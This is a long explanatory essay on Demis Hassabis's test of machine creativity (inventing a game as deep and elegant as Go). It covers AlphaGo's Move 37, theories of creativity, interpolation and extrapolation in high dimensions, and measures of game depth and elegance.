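# Hassabis's test of machine creativity: inventing a game as elegant as Go

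## Move 37 and the three levels of creativity

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, thinks a truly inventive AI system would be able to "invent a game as deep and elegant, and as worthy of study as Go". He wrote this in March 2026 in *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), which looks back on the ten years since DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a world champion at the board game Go. People mostly remember that match for AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game, which professional commentators at first took for a mistake. Hassabis saw Move 37 as a glimpse of what AI might do, but thought true invention would take something more. He listed true creativity among the capabilities that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, would have to show.

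The test reflects Hassabis's background as a games player. He started chess at four, reached master standard at about twelve, and was designing commercial computer games in his teens. He also won the Pentamind, the all-round championship of the Mind Sports Olympiad, five times. In *Dario De Toffoli interviews Demis Hassabis* (De Toffoli, 2019), he explained in October 2015 that he had stopped competing seriously because he had learned fifty or a hundred games, and new ones gave him less joy because most of them resembled games he already knew. He called Go the king of all games for beauty. His test is therefore demanding, and most games that people invent would presumably fail it too.

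Hassabis ran DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. According to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, he stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet.

The rules of Go are short. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player who fills every empty point next to an enemy group captures and removes it. Whoever surrounds more territory wins. Nearly all the remaining rules are a ban on immediately repeating a position and an ending when both players pass. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, summarized the rules in one sentence. Yet the board allows about 10^170 positions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

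### How AlphaGo chose its moves

Chess programs of the 1990s combined rules of thumb written by programmers with very fast calculation. This didn't work for Go because there were too many positions to calculate, and nobody could write down good rules for judging them. Hassabis describes what the team built instead in "Demis Hassabis, DeepMind and AI", an interview in *Game Changer*, a book about DeepMind's later chess program.

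They started with imitation. A neural network, the "policy net", looked at a board position and predicted what a strong player would do next. DeepMind trained it on hundreds of thousands of games between human amateurs, and after about six months' work, in late 2014, it was guessing a professional's move correctly around 55% of the time. Then came a second network, the "value net", which learned to estimate the probability of winning from any given position. AlphaGo also improved through self-play: it played huge numbers of games against itself, and training reinforced whichever strategies won. (Hundreds of thousands of games, in the 2026 essay; in 2022 Hassabis said millions.)

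In a match, AlphaGo used tree search to combine these parts. The policy net proposed a small number of plausible moves, the search explored replies to them and replies to those replies, and the value net helped to judge the resulting positions. AlphaGo then played the move that looked most likely to win. The policy net's early training favoured moves that people play, but the way AlphaGo judged positions did not. AlphaGo could therefore choose an odd-looking move if it got into the search and kept leading to winning positions.

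AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, three times the European champion, 5-0 behind closed doors, and then beat Lee Sedol 4-1 in Seoul in March 2016. DeepMind had known that in long, complicated fights the program sometimes evaluated completely lost positions as winning, and internal tests suggested that this would happen in roughly one game out of five. The team couldn't fix the fault in time, and Lee won the fourth game with a brilliant move that triggered it.

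DeepMind's next programs used less and less human material. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games, starting from completely random play. AlphaZero learned chess and the Japanese game shogi, as well as Go, in the same way. *Probably the smartest brain in Britain* (Whipple, 2018) quotes Hassabis as saying that it went from random chess in the morning to superhuman chess by tea. But DeepMind still gave AlphaZero the rules of each game, including what counted as winning. Hassabis's highest level of creativity, inventing a game, would require a program to come up with those rules itself.

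### What happened in game two

Move 37 was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing one, on the side nearer the centre, to press it towards the edge of the board. Go players learn early that a shoulder hit belongs on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played one on the fifth. Players usually object that playing so high lets the opponent build along the fourth line, with a comfortable amount of territory underneath.

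*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects first-hand stories of surprising AI behaviour, including accounts from two people who worked at DeepMind during the match. David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, was in Seoul and recalled that the move shocked players so much that they wondered whether the program's human operator had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot was watching with colleagues in London, where Lucas Baker, who knew both Go and the software, was explaining the games to the room. Baker stopped talking for a moment, then tried to work out a reason for the move and said that he wouldn't expect to see it in a human game. For the next hour or two, nobody in the room was sure where the game was going.

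Hassabis writes that about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Silver similarly says it led to a pattern in the middle of the board that decided the game. Both men helped make the program, and singling out one stone from a game of some two hundred moves always involves some hindsight. Hassabis's description of the move as showing "foresight" may also suggest the wrong mechanism. AlphaGo could have chosen the move without planning a hundred moves ahead, as long as its search rated positions with that stone slightly higher than the alternatives.

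It is easier to establish that the move was new and that people found the program's ideas useful. Silver says that shoulder hits of this kind are now part of Go knowledge. He also says that during forty days of training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries, then discarded some of them in favour of its own. Top players now study AlphaGo Zero's sequences. Lanctot cites Shin and colleagues (2023), who found that such moves had improved human play.

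### Interpolation, extrapolation, invention

In the July 2022 *Demis Hassabis* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman asked Hassabis whether AI systems could eventually design games that people would find optimally compelling. Hassabis began by defining creativity as coming up with something original that is useful for a purpose, and said there are levels of it.

The lowest level is interpolation, a kind of averaging. A system trained on millions of pictures of cats will produce an average-looking cat if asked for one. The picture may be new, but it falls in the middle of those examples.

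The next level is extrapolation, and Hassabis's example is Move 37. AlphaGo came up with strategies that nobody had thought of, although people had played Go for thousands of years and professionals had studied it for hundreds. Extrapolation produces something beyond the known examples, but Move 37 was still legal under the existing rules of Go and good by the game's existing standard.

Above that is invention, which he tested by asking "could you invent Go", or chess, or something as good as either. At the time, he thought AI could interpolate and extrapolate but couldn't truly invent, though he believed it could one day.

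The second half of the definition, "useful for a purpose", explains much of the gap between the upper two levels. In Go, a move is useful if it helps to win, and the rules determine who wins, so AlphaGo could grade millions of its own games without human judgment. A newly invented game has no built-in measure of whether the game itself is good. Hassabis gave a similar explanation in 2022. He said he could give a human designer a short brief for a game like Go (quick to learn, impossible to master in a lifetime, beautiful, over in a few hours), but no one could yet specify such abstract notions to a machine.

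His later remarks on choosing scientific problems fit the same diagnosis. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation between Hassabis and a senior Google executive, lists the three things DeepMind looks for in a problem: an enormous space of combinations to search, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear objective to maximise or minimise. Playing Go has all three. Inventing Go arguably has the first, since the possible sets of rules are endless, and a good part of the second, since a computer can run any precisely written rules, but it lacks a clear objective.

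Silver is more generous to AlphaGo and considers Move 37 a clear case of a computer exhibiting creativity. He also regards self-play as a creative process, in which the program tries something, keeps it if it works, and accumulates millions of tiny discoveries until some of them add up to an idea that no person has had. Judging by the 2022 scheme, Hassabis wouldn't dispute any of this, but he would class it as extrapolation.

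### How the test took shape

Before the match, Hassabis talked about beauty as a reason why computers found Go hard to play. In the October 2015 interview he told De Toffoli that the game was about patterns, beauty and shapes more than pure calculation, and that computers were usually bad at those things. (He also promised a big surprise within a few months. AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, in private, that same month.)

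Two weeks later, on 4 November, he lectured at the British Museum to an audience that included many television people. Bell (2015), in *Will smart machines out-create us?*, reports him saying that "we are a long way from machines being truly creative", though he didn't think it impossible. He argued that humans had "aesthetic judgement" and that directing films as well as Ridley Scott would be one of the last things a computer could do, if it ever could. Asked how AI might help the creative process, he said that music suited computers better than visuals, which were "incredibly hard". Seven years later, he used a computer-generated picture of a cat as his example of the lowest level of creativity.

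Hassabis evidently never thought that winning at Go would settle whether machines can be creative. When he gave the November lecture, he already had a program that had beaten a professional, and he still called true creativity a long way off. There is nevertheless some truth in the objection that the test became harder once a machine had passed it. Go was supposed to be beyond machines because it takes a sense of beauty, and now that a machine can play it, the machine has to invent something beautiful.

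Hassabis next discussed the subject at length in public in a lecture at the Royal Academy of Arts in London on 17 September 2018, sponsored by the Rothschild Foundation (2018). Two people in the audience wrote about it. Chadwick (2018), in *Creativity and AI at the RA*, remembered Move 37 as a sign that AI was starting out on a "very long path of creativity". She also described his other example, an earlier DeepMind program that learned to tunnel through the bricks in the Atari game Breakout and bounce the ball along the top. Saumarez Smith, in *Demis Hassabis*, recalled the contrast between the older machine that beat a world champion at chess and the newer kind that found counter-intuitive moves in Go. He thought medicine was an obvious use for such systems and art a less obvious one, because art has no underlying systematic order. Neither mentions inventing a game, but both wrote short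 blog posts and may have left it out.

A few months later, in Whipple's profile of December 2018, Hassabis admired the beauty of AlphaZero's chess, which he compared to chess from another planet. He hoped that in the medium term AI would learn to devise hypotheses and experiments and make a breakthrough worthy of a Nobel prize. In the *Game Changer* interview he said that the best scientists have good taste, meaning they know which question to ask. He also said that nobody had yet built a machine that could learn abstract concepts. These remarks contain most of the ideas in the 2022 answer, except the game.

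Hassabis's conversation with Fridman is the earliest of these statements in which he asks outright whether AI could invent Go. He had probably said it before, because he introduced the three levels as the way he answered people who asked him about AI and creativity.

Hassabis laid out the same three levels again on 7 October 2023, at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology panel with Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, two other leading AI researchers (MIT CBMM, *CBMM10 Panel*, 2023). Budd and Scarfe (2026) trace their long essay on AI creativity, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, to that talk, and discuss his levels alongside an older three-way division by the philosopher Margaret Boden.

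In 2022 Hassabis raised the question in an answer about game design and didn't mention AGI. He later used it as a test for AGI in a conversation with James Manyika. The text appeared in an issue for winter and spring 2026, but the two men must have talked after July 2025, since Hassabis mentions that summer's Mathematical Olympiad. Manyika wanted to know how anyone would recognise AGI. Hassabis replied that he would look for obvious cases of invention, such as new physics or a conjecture that mathematicians found really meaningful, and then asked of a candidate system, "could it invent a game as elegant as Go?" He wanted several examples before a system even counted as a candidate, and he also wanted exhaustive testing for flaws.

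Hassabis's wording also changed. In 2022 the target was something "as good as chess or Go". He later dropped chess and added "elegant", then added "deep" and "worthy of study" in his March 2026 essay. He also came to use "creativity" more narrowly. Under the 2022 scheme AI already had two levels of it, but he told Manyika that today's systems lack "true creativity". The oddest change is in what he means by thinking outside the box. In 2022 this was the top level, which AlphaGo hadn't reached. In the 2026 essay Move 37 is a glimpse of AI's potential to think outside the box, and "true original invention" is what's still missing. In both years Move 37 falls short of invention and Go is the standard. The differences in wording shouldn't be read as a change of doctrine, since he was speaking off the cuff in 2022 and writing an anniversary piece in 2026.

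His estimate of when this might happen has changed much more. In the autumn of 2015 he put human-level AI many decades away. In a conversation that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) published in June, he said people would look back in ten years and realise they had been standing in the "foothills of the singularity". In August, when he changed jobs, he wrote to his staff that AGI was close. In the note, as Nolan reports it, he neither claims that any system has passed his test of invention nor withdraws the test. If he still holds to both the test and the forecast, he must expect a machine to invent something as good as Go fairly soon.

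## Inventing a game as evidence of general intelligence

Hassabis's argument from human invention to AGI seems to rest on three premises. The first is that invention differs in kind from extrapolation, so finding brilliant moves in Go doesn't show that a program could invent the game. The second is that an AGI must match everything the human brain can do, and the third is that human brains have invented things like Go and general relativity. If all three are true, a system that can't invent such things isn't an AGI, however well it does everything else.

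The premise about matching the brain is really a definition of general intelligence. In his conversation with Manyika, Hassabis calls the brain the only proof that general intelligence is possible, and concludes that nobody can be sure they have built a fully general system until it can do everything the brain's architecture can. He was blunter at Davos in early 2026, where Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, quotes him as asking for "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all". That includes founding a new genre of art, as Picasso did, and he would add the physical skills of elite athletes.

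This makes invention necessary for AGI but not sufficient. A program that only designed games might design a great one and be useless at everything else. Hassabis therefore adds conditions, most fully in a second interview with Fridman in 2025, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. The inventions should come from more than one field. To check for consistency, he would run the system through tens of thousands of cognitive tasks and give a few hundred of the world's top experts a month or two to find an obvious flaw. Fridman objected that people have obvious flaws too, citing his own way of talking. This is a fair objection, since experts given a month could find an obvious flaw in any individual human.

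### Whether invention differs in kind

Boden also divided creativity into three types, which Du Sautoy (2019) illustrates in *The Creativity Code* with cases from mathematics and the arts. Combinational creativity joins ideas that nobody had joined before, as when the architect Zaha Hadid drew on the paintings of Kazimir Malevich. Exploratory creativity pushes at the limits of an existing set of rules. For example, mathematicians spent 150 years classifying the building blocks of symmetry, working from the same four axioms throughout. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves. Du Sautoy's example is the square root of minus one, a number that many mathematicians had believed could not exist.

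Extrapolation matches exploration fairly well, and invention matches transformation. Interpolation matches combination poorly, because an average-looking cat doesn't combine anything surprising and a good combination can be very far from average. Hassabis's three levels have no obvious place for combinations, though he told Manyika that connections between distant fields would produce the biggest advances of the next ten to twenty years.

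Boden also valued exploration more than Hassabis seems to. According to Du Sautoy, she estimated that it accounts for 97% of human creativity, and Budd and Scarfe quote her remark that Nobel Prizes go to ingenious problem solving within an established science. That description fits the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which Hassabis shared for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists had been trying to do this for fifty years. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that solving a problem like that is not the kind of creativity he means.

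The boundary between exploratory and transformational creativity is also unclear. Budd and Scarfe class AlphaGo and its successors as exploratory because they stayed within the rules of Go. Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, argues that AlphaGo was transformational. Boden defined a conceptual space as a disciplined way of thinking that a social group knows and values, and Go players' way of thinking included proverbs such as "the second line is the route to defeat". AlphaGo introduced a standard sequence that repeatedly plays along the second line. For Halina, this transforms the space even though the rules stay the same. Budd and Scarfe admit that the boundary is partly subjective.

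Changing the rulebook isn't hard, either. Du Sautoy suggests transforming a system by dropping a constraint and seeing what emerges, and a computer can easily delete a rule of Go. Nearly all the resulting games will be bad, and the hard part is choosing which to keep. Budd and Scarfe report that Boden thought Karl Sims had built a plausibly transformational program in 1991, but presumably nobody thought that program was an AGI.

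The premise needs rewording. Suppose DeepMind wrote down a formula for a good game and had a program search through sets of rules for high scores. The program would produce new games, but this would still be extrapolation under Hassabis's scheme, because people had supplied both the space of possible rules and the goal. The remaining difference is that an inventor has to supply the standard of success, while in extrapolation someone else supplies it. That difference is important but a matter of degree, since designers can supply more or less of the standard.

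### Interpolation in many dimensions

The two lower levels, interpolation and extrapolation, also have a problem. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation exactly. It treats each example in a dataset as a point, with one coordinate for every number needed to describe it, so a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in 784 dimensions. The convex hull of the dataset is the set of all weighted averages of its points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A new point counts as interpolation if it falls inside the hull and as extrapolation otherwise. This definition is a natural way to make Hassabis's talk of averaging precise.

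In high dimensions, however, almost nothing new falls inside the hull. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that this is because most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies close to its surface. In a 100-dimensional ball, the outermost 5% of the radius contains more than 99% of the volume. New points therefore tend to land near the edge, where no average of the old points can reach. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points scattered evenly through a ball of *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless the dataset has more than about 2^(*d*/2)/*d* points. For 100 dimensions, that is roughly eleven trillion examples, and every two extra dimensions nearly double the number.

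They found the same pattern in real pictures. In one experiment, they used a trained image-recognition network to compute features for photographs, then checked whether new photographs fell inside the hull of about a million old ones. With ten of the features, 90% of the new photographs did, but with thirty, 1% did.

By this definition, Hassabis's average-looking cat is an extrapolation, because a picture with thousands of pixels will almost never be an exact weighted average of earlier pictures. Almost nothing would belong to his lowest level. Move 37 would count as an extrapolation, but so would nearly everything else a neural network produces.

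Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that this is the wrong space to measure in. The study trained a second network to compress the activity of the last layer of image classifiers, which has 128 artificial neurons. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to classify pictures just as accurately. In the compressed space, most new pictures did lie inside the hull, and the better classifiers needed fewer dimensions. Being inside the hull mattered less than being close to a training example.

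Balestriero and colleagues showed that even data that vary in only one way can curve through many dimensions, so that new points fall outside the convex hull of the existing data. But whether a picture is an average of others depends on the coordinates, and someone who calls a generated cat average is thinking of its ears and fur, not its pixels. Hassabis can therefore use interpolation and extrapolation as informal descriptions, but he can't use them as measurements without specifying the coordinates. Invention doesn't have this problem, because he defines it as making a framework rather than by distance from earlier examples.

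### Where AlphaGo Zero belongs

AlphaGo Zero is hard to place in the scheme because it had no human games to average or go beyond. Its only examples were its own games, which began as random play. If extrapolation means going beyond the examples a system has seen, almost everything AlphaGo Zero learned was extrapolation, including corner sequences that people had known for centuries. If it means finding something new to the world, those rediscoveries don't count. Boden called the first kind psychological creativity, which produces an idea that is new to whoever has it, and the second historical creativity, which produces an idea that nobody has had before. AlphaGo Zero achieved both, but it still falls short of invention because DeepMind gave it the rules and the goal.

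Silver rates this sort of learning more highly. In MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019), he said that building knowledge from scratch is "almost the essence of creativity", because no human supplied the insights. He described a chess game in which AlphaZero gave up four pawns in a row and tried to give up a fifth. Its opponent Stockfish, the top conventional chess program, evaluated its own position as easily winning. Stockfish evaluated positions by human standards, and AlphaZero had learned different ones. But Silver conceded that if you change the rules of a game, a person doesn't need another 2,000 years to figure out how to play.

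Halina uses two variants of Go to show how serious that limitation is. Tibetan Go awards extra points for occupying all four corners of the board, and in the Korean variant bangneki the loser pays a fixed wager for every ten points of the margin. Human players adapt easily to these rules, but AlphaGo couldn't play either game successfully because it was trained for a single version of Go. A game designer has to imagine how play would change if a rule changed, and AlphaGo had no way to do this.

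Budd and Scarfe take a position between Silver's and Hassabis's. They think a creative idea has to originate in the system that produces it, meaning that the way the system works must reliably lead to ideas of that sort. A monkey that typed *Hamlet* by luck wouldn't qualify. They accept that Move 37 originated in AlphaGo. Self-play gives a program its own history of ideas, in which each strategy grows out of earlier ones, and they consider this more creative than what language models do with borrowed text.

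They also think the understanding it produces is shallow. Their most striking evidence comes from KataGo, a later Go program that is stronger than AlphaGo. Researchers led by Adam Gleave trained an opponent that beat it 97% of the time by luring it into blunders rather than by playing good Go. A human expert learned to do the same. Extra training against such tricks reduced the success rate only to 17.5%. This suggests that KataGo had missed something basic, but human professionals also had blind spots until AlphaGo exposed them, and people still credit them with understanding Go.

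### What human brains have done

Human brains invented Go only collectively, as the game has no known single inventor. Halina says that people have played it for over 3,000 years, while Hassabis says 2,000 or more in the Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) published. The rules changed over that time. Early boards had 17 lines a side instead of 19, and the points that compensate White for moving second became standard only in the twentieth century. General relativity is a better example of what one brain can do, although Einstein relied on Marcel Grossmann for much of the mathematics.

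If Go took generations of players to produce, it seems harsh to expect one system to match it in one attempt. A developer can run thousands of copies of a system and have them play and revise each other's games for the equivalent of centuries, which might be a fairer comparison. In his descriptions of the test, Hassabis doesn't specify how many copies or how much time a machine may use.

A related objection is that most people never invent anything comparable to Go or relativity, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Kantrowitz raised a version of this with Hassabis, suggesting that a system able to do everything on his list would be superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed because individual humans have come up with new theories, which he said is rare but possible with the human brain's architecture. He would reserve "superintelligence" for things that no brain can do, such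 as thinking in 14 dimensions.

According to this reply, ordinary people pass because they have the same kind of brain as Einstein. Hassabis doesn't apply this reasoning to machines, which have to invent a great game themselves. If a future model does so, he presumably won't decide that every earlier model with the same architecture was already an AGI. One reason to treat people and machines differently is that brains have a long record of invention. But the test then compares one system with the best of humanity, and a system could fail it while being as general as a typical person.

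Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, suggested a less strict reading in May 2026, taking Hassabis's examples as categories rather than thresholds. A system would have to be able to invent games and theories, but not ones equal to Go or relativity. Most people would pass, since children make up games all the time. This answers the objection, but it is hard to reconcile with what Hassabis said, since he asked for a game "as deep" and "as elegant" as Go and for the highest levels of human creativity. It may also make the game test too easy, because programs were already designing modest games years before people talked about AGI being close.

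### Posing the Riemann hypothesis and rediscovering relativity

Hassabis pairs the game with two tests from science. One is to pose a conjecture as important as the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859. It says that a certain function, closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed, equals zero only at some well-understood points and along a single line. AI proved the hypothesis in November 2026.

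In 2025 Hassabis told Fridman that AI might eventually solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that include the Riemann hypothesis. He thought that coming up with a conjecture of that quality was far harder. To pass the test, an AI would have to pose such a conjecture, and a proof would not be enough.

A proof has a fixed target, and other mathematicians or a computer can check every step, just as the rules of Go determine who has won. No such check can establish whether a conjecture is a good one. Anybody can generate unsettled statements about numbers, and nearly all of them are uninteresting. Hassabis says a good conjecture splits the possibilities in two, so that people learn something useful whether it turns out true or false. Judging that takes a sense of where the whole subject is going. Riemann mentioned his hypothesis only in passing, in a paper about counting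 primes, and set the proof aside because he didn't need it there. Mathematicians recognised how much depended on it later. They might also need decades to recognise the value of a machine's conjecture, although Hassabis would accept a quicker verdict from mathematicians of the calibre of Terence Tao.

The two skills overlap. A long proof may need new definitions and smaller conjectures, and a system that comes up with good ones is doing some of what Hassabis wants. But someone else chose what to prove. AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system in which language models rewrite programs and an automatic scorer picks the best, also worked on a problem people had posed. Budd and Scarfe describe how it found a way to multiply 4-by-4 grids of numbers in 48 multiplications, when the comparable record had been 49 since 1969. Solutions to this problem are easy to score by counting the multiplications.

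The other test is to train a system only on what people knew before Einstein and see whether it arrives at relativity. Hassabis suggested a cutoff of 1900 to Fridman, which would require the system to find both special and general relativity, and 1910 to Manyika, which would leave only general relativity. He told Manyika that current systems clearly could not do this. This test is easier to mark than the others because the right answer is known. For the same reason, it tests only for psychological creativity, and the experimenters would have to avoid giving the answer away in their questions.

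*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that language models would fail Hassabis's test. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, says that Hassabis's ranking of scientific invention as the highest form of creativity prompted the inquiry. The paper distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: induction finds patterns in data, deduction derives what follows from premises, and abduction forms a new hypothesis to explain something surprising. Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are structurally incapable of the abductive "jump" that scientific invention needs.

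On this account, induction couldn't have produced general relativity because Newton's theory already fitted the data almost perfectly. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that bodies fall at the same rate whatever their mass. The one known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Zahavy allows that a current model could plausibly deduce the theory from Einstein's assumptions, and might even catch the mistake that delayed Einstein and Grossmann by two years. But it would still need the key assumption, that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Einstein arrived at this assumption by imagining someone falling off a roof, and Zahavy thinks a machine would need an interactive simulated world to do something similar.

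The historical argument against induction is strong, but it is less clear that invention in physics requires imagined physical experience. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, point out that Max Planck needed none in 1900, when he proposed that energy comes in packets. Planck had plenty of measurements, though, so his case doesn't answer Zahavy's point about scarce data. Balani and Panda suspect that language models instead lack a physical penalty for being wrong that would force them to revise. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) cites another reply, by Gangloff, who argues that the jump isn't a single ability and that tests should measure its different mechanisms separately. Hassabis told Fridman that he used to believe a machine had to act in the world to understand intuitive physics, until DeepMind's video generator Veo learned a surprising amount from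 watching videos.

Zahavy limits the proposed remedy to the physical sciences. A board game is fully defined by its rules, which a computer can simulate exactly. A machine trying to invent a rival to Go would therefore already have the simulated world that Zahavy thinks a physicist needs. It would still have to work out which games were worth playing.

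## What makes a game as deep and elegant as Go

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022, Hassabis gave a brief for a human designer. The game should take five minutes to learn, many lifetimes to master, and three or four hours to play, and it should be beautiful. He said it might also need "a few other things".

The test should also require originality, because Go on a 21-by-21 board would otherwise meet every condition. Loukides (2017), in *Can AI create a new game?*, had already challenged AI researchers to build a program that could invent a game as interesting as chess or Go. Loukides excluded obvious variations on existing games and wanted something "completely, shockingly new".

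### Checking the brief

Playing time is the easiest condition to check, because a program can play a new game thousands of times and count the moves. A 200-move game of Go that lasts three and a half hours allows about a minute per move. Playing time also depends on the time limit the players choose, and some Japanese title matches take two days.

A computer can only partly check whether people could learn a game in five minutes. It can easily measure the length of rules written in a game description language, a formal notation that a computer can run, but that length depends on the notation. Go's rules are shorter in a language that has a word for "surrounded" than in one where the programmer has to define it. Short rules can also be confusing. Go beginners learn to place and capture stones in minutes, but often can't tell when the game is over or which groups are dead. A designer would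 have to test the game on real learners, though twenty of them and an afternoon would probably be enough.

Hassabis's brief doesn't include fairness, which computers can check well. In 2022 he imagined a tool that would play a designer's game tens of millions of times overnight and adjust the rules until the sides were balanced. He said this balancing normally takes hundreds of human testers thousands of hours.

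That leaves mastery and beauty, which are much harder.

### Measuring depth

A game that takes many lifetimes to master must have depth, meaning that there is a lot to learn before play stops improving. The number of possible positions is a poor measure of depth. Hassabis pointed out in 2016 that Go has more than a googol (10^100) times as many positions as chess. Go does not take a googol times as long to master. Even a simple game can have a huge number of positions. *Solvability In Games*, an essay on game design, gives the example of tic-tac-toe on a 200-by-200 board, which has more than 10^4,000 legal positions. If three in a row still wins, the first player can force a win on the third move.

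In *Depth in Strategic Games* (2017), Lantz, Isaksen and colleagues proposed a better definition of depth. It is based on the strongest strategy that fits within a player's computing resources, which are the number of calculations the player can make, the memory available, and how long a description of the strategy can be. In a deep game, as these resources increase, the strongest strategy improves through many steps before it reaches perfect play. They call this the strategy ladder.

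Shallow games have a simple best strategy, sometimes what Lantz and colleagues call "one weird trick". In Nim, where players take objects from piles, a short calculation in binary gives a perfect move every time. Other games reward only search. If a designer tossed a coin to decide who wins in each possible final position, there would be no patterns to learn, and players could improve only by looking further ahead. Lantz and colleagues think that games of pure search don't feel deep and don't support lifelong learning. A deep game has enough order for players to discover rules of thumb that save some searching, but not so much that one rule decides every move.

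Human players can also be ranked in a ladder. In the essay *Defining the Abstract* (2000), J. Mark Thompson suggested sorting a game's players into classes, each of which regularly loses to the one above, and measuring the game's depth by the number of classes. Thompson had heard that Go was the deepest of the classical games by this measure.

Chess's Elo rating system gives a way to count the steps on the ladder. A player rated *D* points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) per game on average. If each step means winning 75% of games, *D* is 400 × log10(3), or about 191 points. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,900 points separate a beginner from a champion. The ladder then has about 15 steps. If each step means winning only 60% of games, a step is about 70 points and the same ladder has about 41. Step counts are therefore useful only for comparing games with the same winning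 percentage per step.

A designer can also lengthen the ladder without giving players anything more to learn. In *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong imagines a version of chess won by whoever wins more of ten games. The better player wins this version more reliably, so the ladder has more steps. Even a best-of-three match has this effect. Ignoring draws, someone who wins 67% of single games wins 75% of such matches, so a step shrinks from 191 points to about 126, and the 15 steps become 23.

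Luck, by contrast, reduces the number of levels. In an example from the same post, players flip a three-sided coin to decide whether one of them wins immediately or they play chess for the win. Nobody can win more than two-thirds of the time, so no player can reach the 75% win rate that separates one level from the next. One commenter noted that the deepest game by this measure would be comparing heights, with about seven billion levels.

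Another suggestion in the discussion is to plot a program's Elo rating against the computation it uses, which is close to what Lantz and colleagues propose. This deals with the height contest, because more computation doesn't make a player taller. It doesn't deal with the ten-game match, so researchers would also have to account for the length of each contest. The curve also depends on which program is playing, so *Game Complexity vs Strategic Depth* (2019) recommends testing a set of benchmark games with a range of programs and several measures to see whether the results agree.

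### Elegance in Go and chess

*Elegance in Game Design* (Browne, 2012) relates elegance to a game's simplicity, clarity and efficiency. It also uses *shibui*, a term from Japanese aesthetics, for a more complex quality that includes depth. Hassabis's "deep and elegant" is closer to shibui than to Browne's elegance. *Elegance*, a web page on game design that credits Browne's paper, defines elegance as the ratio of depth to complexity. Under this definition, halving the rules increases elegance as much as doubling the depth, which seems too generous to very small games.

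Browne estimated both qualities for several example games by analysing each game's complexity. Preliminary results suggested that the shibui estimates were more reliable than the elegance estimates. The work is somewhat encouraging for Hassabis's test, since he wants both qualities at once, but a score based on complexity can't show that people find a game beautiful.

Thompson's essay lists four qualities a game needs to last. Besides depth, it needs clarity, so that an ordinary person can judge which move is best without making a career of the game. It needs drama, so that a player who is behind can still recover and win. It also needs decisiveness, so that a player can eventually get far enough ahead to be sure of winning. Thompson thinks clarity conflicts with depth, because a usable method for always finding the best move would make the game perfectly clear but leave it no depth. He thinks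 drama also conflicts with decisiveness, because a game never ends if the player who is behind can always recover.

Go does well on nearly all of these qualities. It has one kind of piece, and the rules fit in a sentence. Beginners can see that a stone is about to be captured, and proverbs help them with larger decisions. The board is big enough for a player to lose a fight in one corner and make up for it elsewhere. White's compensation for moving second usually includes half a point, so one player has to win. Clarity is probably Go's weakest quality, since a beginner's first game is hard to count.

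Chess is deep, but few people could learn it in five minutes, because it has six kinds of piece, each with its own way of moving, and special rules for castling, promotion and capturing a pawn in passing. It is also less decisive at the top level. Thompson imagines a world championship match that finishes 3–2 with 45 draws, and wonders whether ten more games would have produced a different champion. The drama is also subtle at that level, since a grandmaster may resign after losing a single pawn.

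Hassabis has a good defence of some of the extra rules in chess. He told Fridman in 2022 that chess is compelling largely because the bishop and the knight move in completely different ways but are worth about the same. A player can swap one for the other without an obvious loss, but then has to steer towards a different type of position, open for the bishop or blocked for the knight.

Chess would still score badly for simplicity, and Hassabis's recent versions of the test mention only Go. But a machine that had invented chess would be an astonishing inventor, and it would be odd to fail it over a rule like castling. Elegance is therefore better treated as a preference than as a strict requirement, while the case for requiring depth is much stronger.

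### Giving the goal to a machine

Hassabis thought in 2022 that AI systems couldn't work from such a brief because they lacked high-level concepts that they truly understood and could combine. In his 2025 Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he objected instead that the request was too vague. He thought AI systems were good at small improvements to something specific, such as a method for multiplying matrices, but wouldn't be able to narrow the prompt "invent a game as good as Go" down to something tractable.

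The first objection no longer holds. A leading model of late 2026 can take the brief in plain English, explain why depth and clarity conflict, and apply both ideas to a set of rules. The second objection also seems outdated. A model working as an agent can write rules, program the game, train players through self-play, and revise any rules that lead to short or one-sided games. This process narrows the prompt to something tractable, but it doesn't guarantee a good game.

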